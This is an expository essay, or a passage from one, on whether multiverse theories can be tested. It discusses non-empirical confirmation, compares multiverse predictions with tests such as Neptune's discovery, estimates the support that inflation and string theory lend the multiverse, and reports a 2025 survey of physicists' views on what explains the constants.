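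Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory, replies in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that string theory has alternatives. Suitable assumptions can rule out the alternatives to any theory, he argues, but those assumptions may be wrong. He is more concerned that people pile up arguments for what they already believe, and that only experiments reliably stop them. *Physics is not in danger of abandoning empiricism*, a physicist's reply to Ellis and Silk, accepts the Bayesian approach but says that we should give considerable weight to the possibility that nobody has thought of the right theory yet. Daniele Oriti argues in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that physicists should deliberately develop many competing theories, since failing to find alternatives means little if few people were searching.

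The argument from past success has its own problems. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) argues that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are awkward precedents for string theory. It also predicts that string theorists will use Dawid's arguments to justify their theory's dominance.

Dawid claims less than some critics suggest. In Bayesian philosophy, confirming a theory means only raising its probability, and Dawid says that no non-empirical argument has ever settled a question in any science. He also thinks the three arguments are significant only in combination.

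Another of Dawid's restrictions matters more for the multiverse. The arguments are meant to show that a theory is viable, which Dawid defines as agreeing with all the data that a certain range of experiments could produce. They apply only to theories that make predictions, at least in principle, so they could support string theory or inflation. But two theories that agree about everything we can measure, and disagree only about whether other universes exist, are equally viable. To conclude from a parent theory's viability that other universes exist, we must also assume that the theory is true about things we cannot observe.

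### How multiverse tests differ from ordinary ones

Every test in science relies on auxiliary assumptions, and scientists often save a good theory by changing one. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found that planet, Neptune, within about one degree of its predicted position. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's unexpected motion, but that planet did not exist, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

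So physicists may reasonably change the measure or the observer weight when a multiverse prediction fails, but they often cannot check the new assumption. Anyone with a good telescope could look for Neptune. Astronomers can also check assumptions about how galaxies and stars form, because these processes happen in our universe. They cannot survey other universes to check the ensemble prior, and no proposed experiment would show which measure is right. The prior and the measure would both have to follow from a deeper theory that physicists had tested in other ways.

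It also matters whether physicists could have adjusted the prediction to fit the data, though they need not have made it before the data were known. Carroll points out that Einstein became much more confident in general relativity when he found that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. This old evidence counted because Einstein's theory had nothing that could be adjusted to fit it. Multiverse calculations have several adjustable parts, so their agreement with a known value is much less impressive.

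The last difference is whether a rival theory gives the data a definite likelihood. If Neptune had been equally likely to be anywhere along the band of sky where planets move, the chance of finding it within a degree of the predicted place would have been about 1 in 180. Many supporters of a single universe do not offer any comparable figure for the constants. The table compares five cases:

| Test | Can anyone check the assumptions separately? | Did physicists fix the prediction first? | Does a rival give the result a definite likelihood? |
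|---|---|---|---|
| Position of Neptune | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing solar neutrinos | Yes, with a detector for all three types | Yes | Yes, a shortfall in the total if neutrinos do not change type |
| Value of Λ | Partly, but not the prior or the measure | Only as a very broad range | Only if the rival says that Λ is zero |
| Mass limit of neutron stars | Partly, through nuclear physics | Yes, but Smolin later raised it | Roughly, since conventional theories allow heavier stars |
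| Sandora's predictions about life | Partly, by studying other planets | Yes, but they change with the model | Only under some single-universe theories |

The multiverse tests are therefore weaker than the best tests in physics, but not entirely different in kind. The neutron star test, which was in some ways the best of the three, also tested a multiverse theory.

Other multiverse theories can also be rivals. Cosmological natural selection implies that Λ is below the level that would prevent galaxies, and probably not far below it. In *A perspective on the landscape problem*, Smolin quotes a 1997 book that expected a small Λ for this reason. The 1998 discovery therefore did little to show which kind of multiverse was right.

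### Support from inflation and string theory

Many physicists believe in the multiverse because other theories imply it, not because of any prediction about the constants. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) argues that the multiverse is a consequence of theories that experiments could refute, rather than a theory itself. We already accept some consequences of this kind. For example, physicists take seriously general relativity's description of the inside of a black hole, although nobody could go in and report back.

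Comparing eternal inflation to the interior of a black hole is only partly fair. Physicists can drop eternal inflation and still keep inflation, but they cannot drop what general relativity implies about the region just inside a black hole and keep the equations that work outside. The evidence for inflation, such as the flatness of space, concerns what happened in our own region, and a version of inflation that ended everywhere would explain it equally well. The evidence therefore raises the probability of eternal inflation and of the other versions, but does not favour eternal inflation over them.

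Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inflation has a 50% chance of having happened, a 60% chance of being eternal if it did, and a 30% chance of producing regions with different constants if it is eternal. The probability of a multiverse from this source is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09.

If new evidence made inflation certain, the probability would rise only to 18%. Raising it further would require theoretical work showing that any realistic model of inflation is eternal or that string theory really allows many kinds of universe. Traces of gravitational waves in the microwave background would be such evidence for inflation. According to *A perspective on the landscape problem*, the ekpyrotic model, a rival in which the universe goes through repeated cycles, predicts that none will be observable. If astronomers ruled out inflation instead, it could no longer be used to argue for the multiverse.

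A limit on the number of states in string theory could also weaken the case for the multiverse. The values of Λ that allow galaxies make up less than one part in 10^50 of the natural range, and perhaps only one part in 10^120. If string theory has 10^500 states, with values of Λ spread evenly over that range, a huge number of them would allow galaxies even at the smaller fraction. If it had only 10^40 states, spread the same way, the chance that any of them allowed galaxies would be less than one in ten billion, and the multiverse would no longer explain why Λ is small.

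Some string theorists suspect that the theory has no long-lived states with positive vacuum energy. If they are right, string theory would not support false-vacuum eternal inflation or the usual explanation of Λ. It could still support a model like Huang's, in which Λ is negative.

But refuting these parent theories would not refute every multiverse. Sidan A, Tom Banks and Willy Fischler (2026), in *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies*, describe one that does not rely on eternal inflation. In their model, universes with many different values of Λ exist inside black holes in a much larger universe. They say nobody inside one of these universes could verify the details, at least until a catastrophe that would probably end all life there. The model might explain why Λ is small, but it illustrates Ellis and Silk's complaint better than most.

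### What physicists think

Physicists are divided on what explains the constants. Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, report the views of 1,675 people who answered an online questionnaire from the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* between July and September 2025. One question asked what explains the values of the constants and their apparent suitability for life:

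| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Brute facts that need no further explanation | 26.0% |
| Selection in a multiverse | 19.9% |
| A principle that sets their values | 15.7% |
| No opinion | 12.6% |
| Other | 10.6% |
| An intelligent designer | 8.9% |
| A Darwinian process, such as universes forming inside black holes | 6.2% |

The respondents were readers of the magazine and members of the society who chose to take part. Afshordi and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot rather than a precise estimate of what physicists in general think. The quoted statistical errors of about one percentage point do not account for the possibility that people with strong opinions were more likely to answer. Brute fact was also the most popular answer, with 33%, in a smaller survey of 85 scientists at a 2024 conference on black holes.

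The ranking depends on how one groups the answers. The Darwinian option resembles cosmological natural selection, which also involves many universes. Adding the people who chose it to those who chose selection in a multiverse gives 436, compared with 433 who chose brute fact. The question also did not ask whether other universes exist. Someone could believe in them and still think the constants have no explanation, or that a principle sets them.

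Eighty-seven respondents chose both selection in a multiverse and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, compared with about 36 expected if the answers had been unrelated. The two ideas are logically separate, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in how willing people are in general to believe in unseen worlds, rather than from the evidence about constants.

A poll like this can show that there is no consensus, but not who is right. It also cannot supply a likelihood for the observed constants under the brute-fact view, the most popular answer in the survey, which does not specify one. If the constants simply are what they are, one person may say that any value was equally likely, which makes ours extremely improbable, and another may say that no other value was possible, which makes ours certain. Until supporters of the brute-fact view choose between these,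 nobody can calculate how strongly the data favour the multiverse over it.
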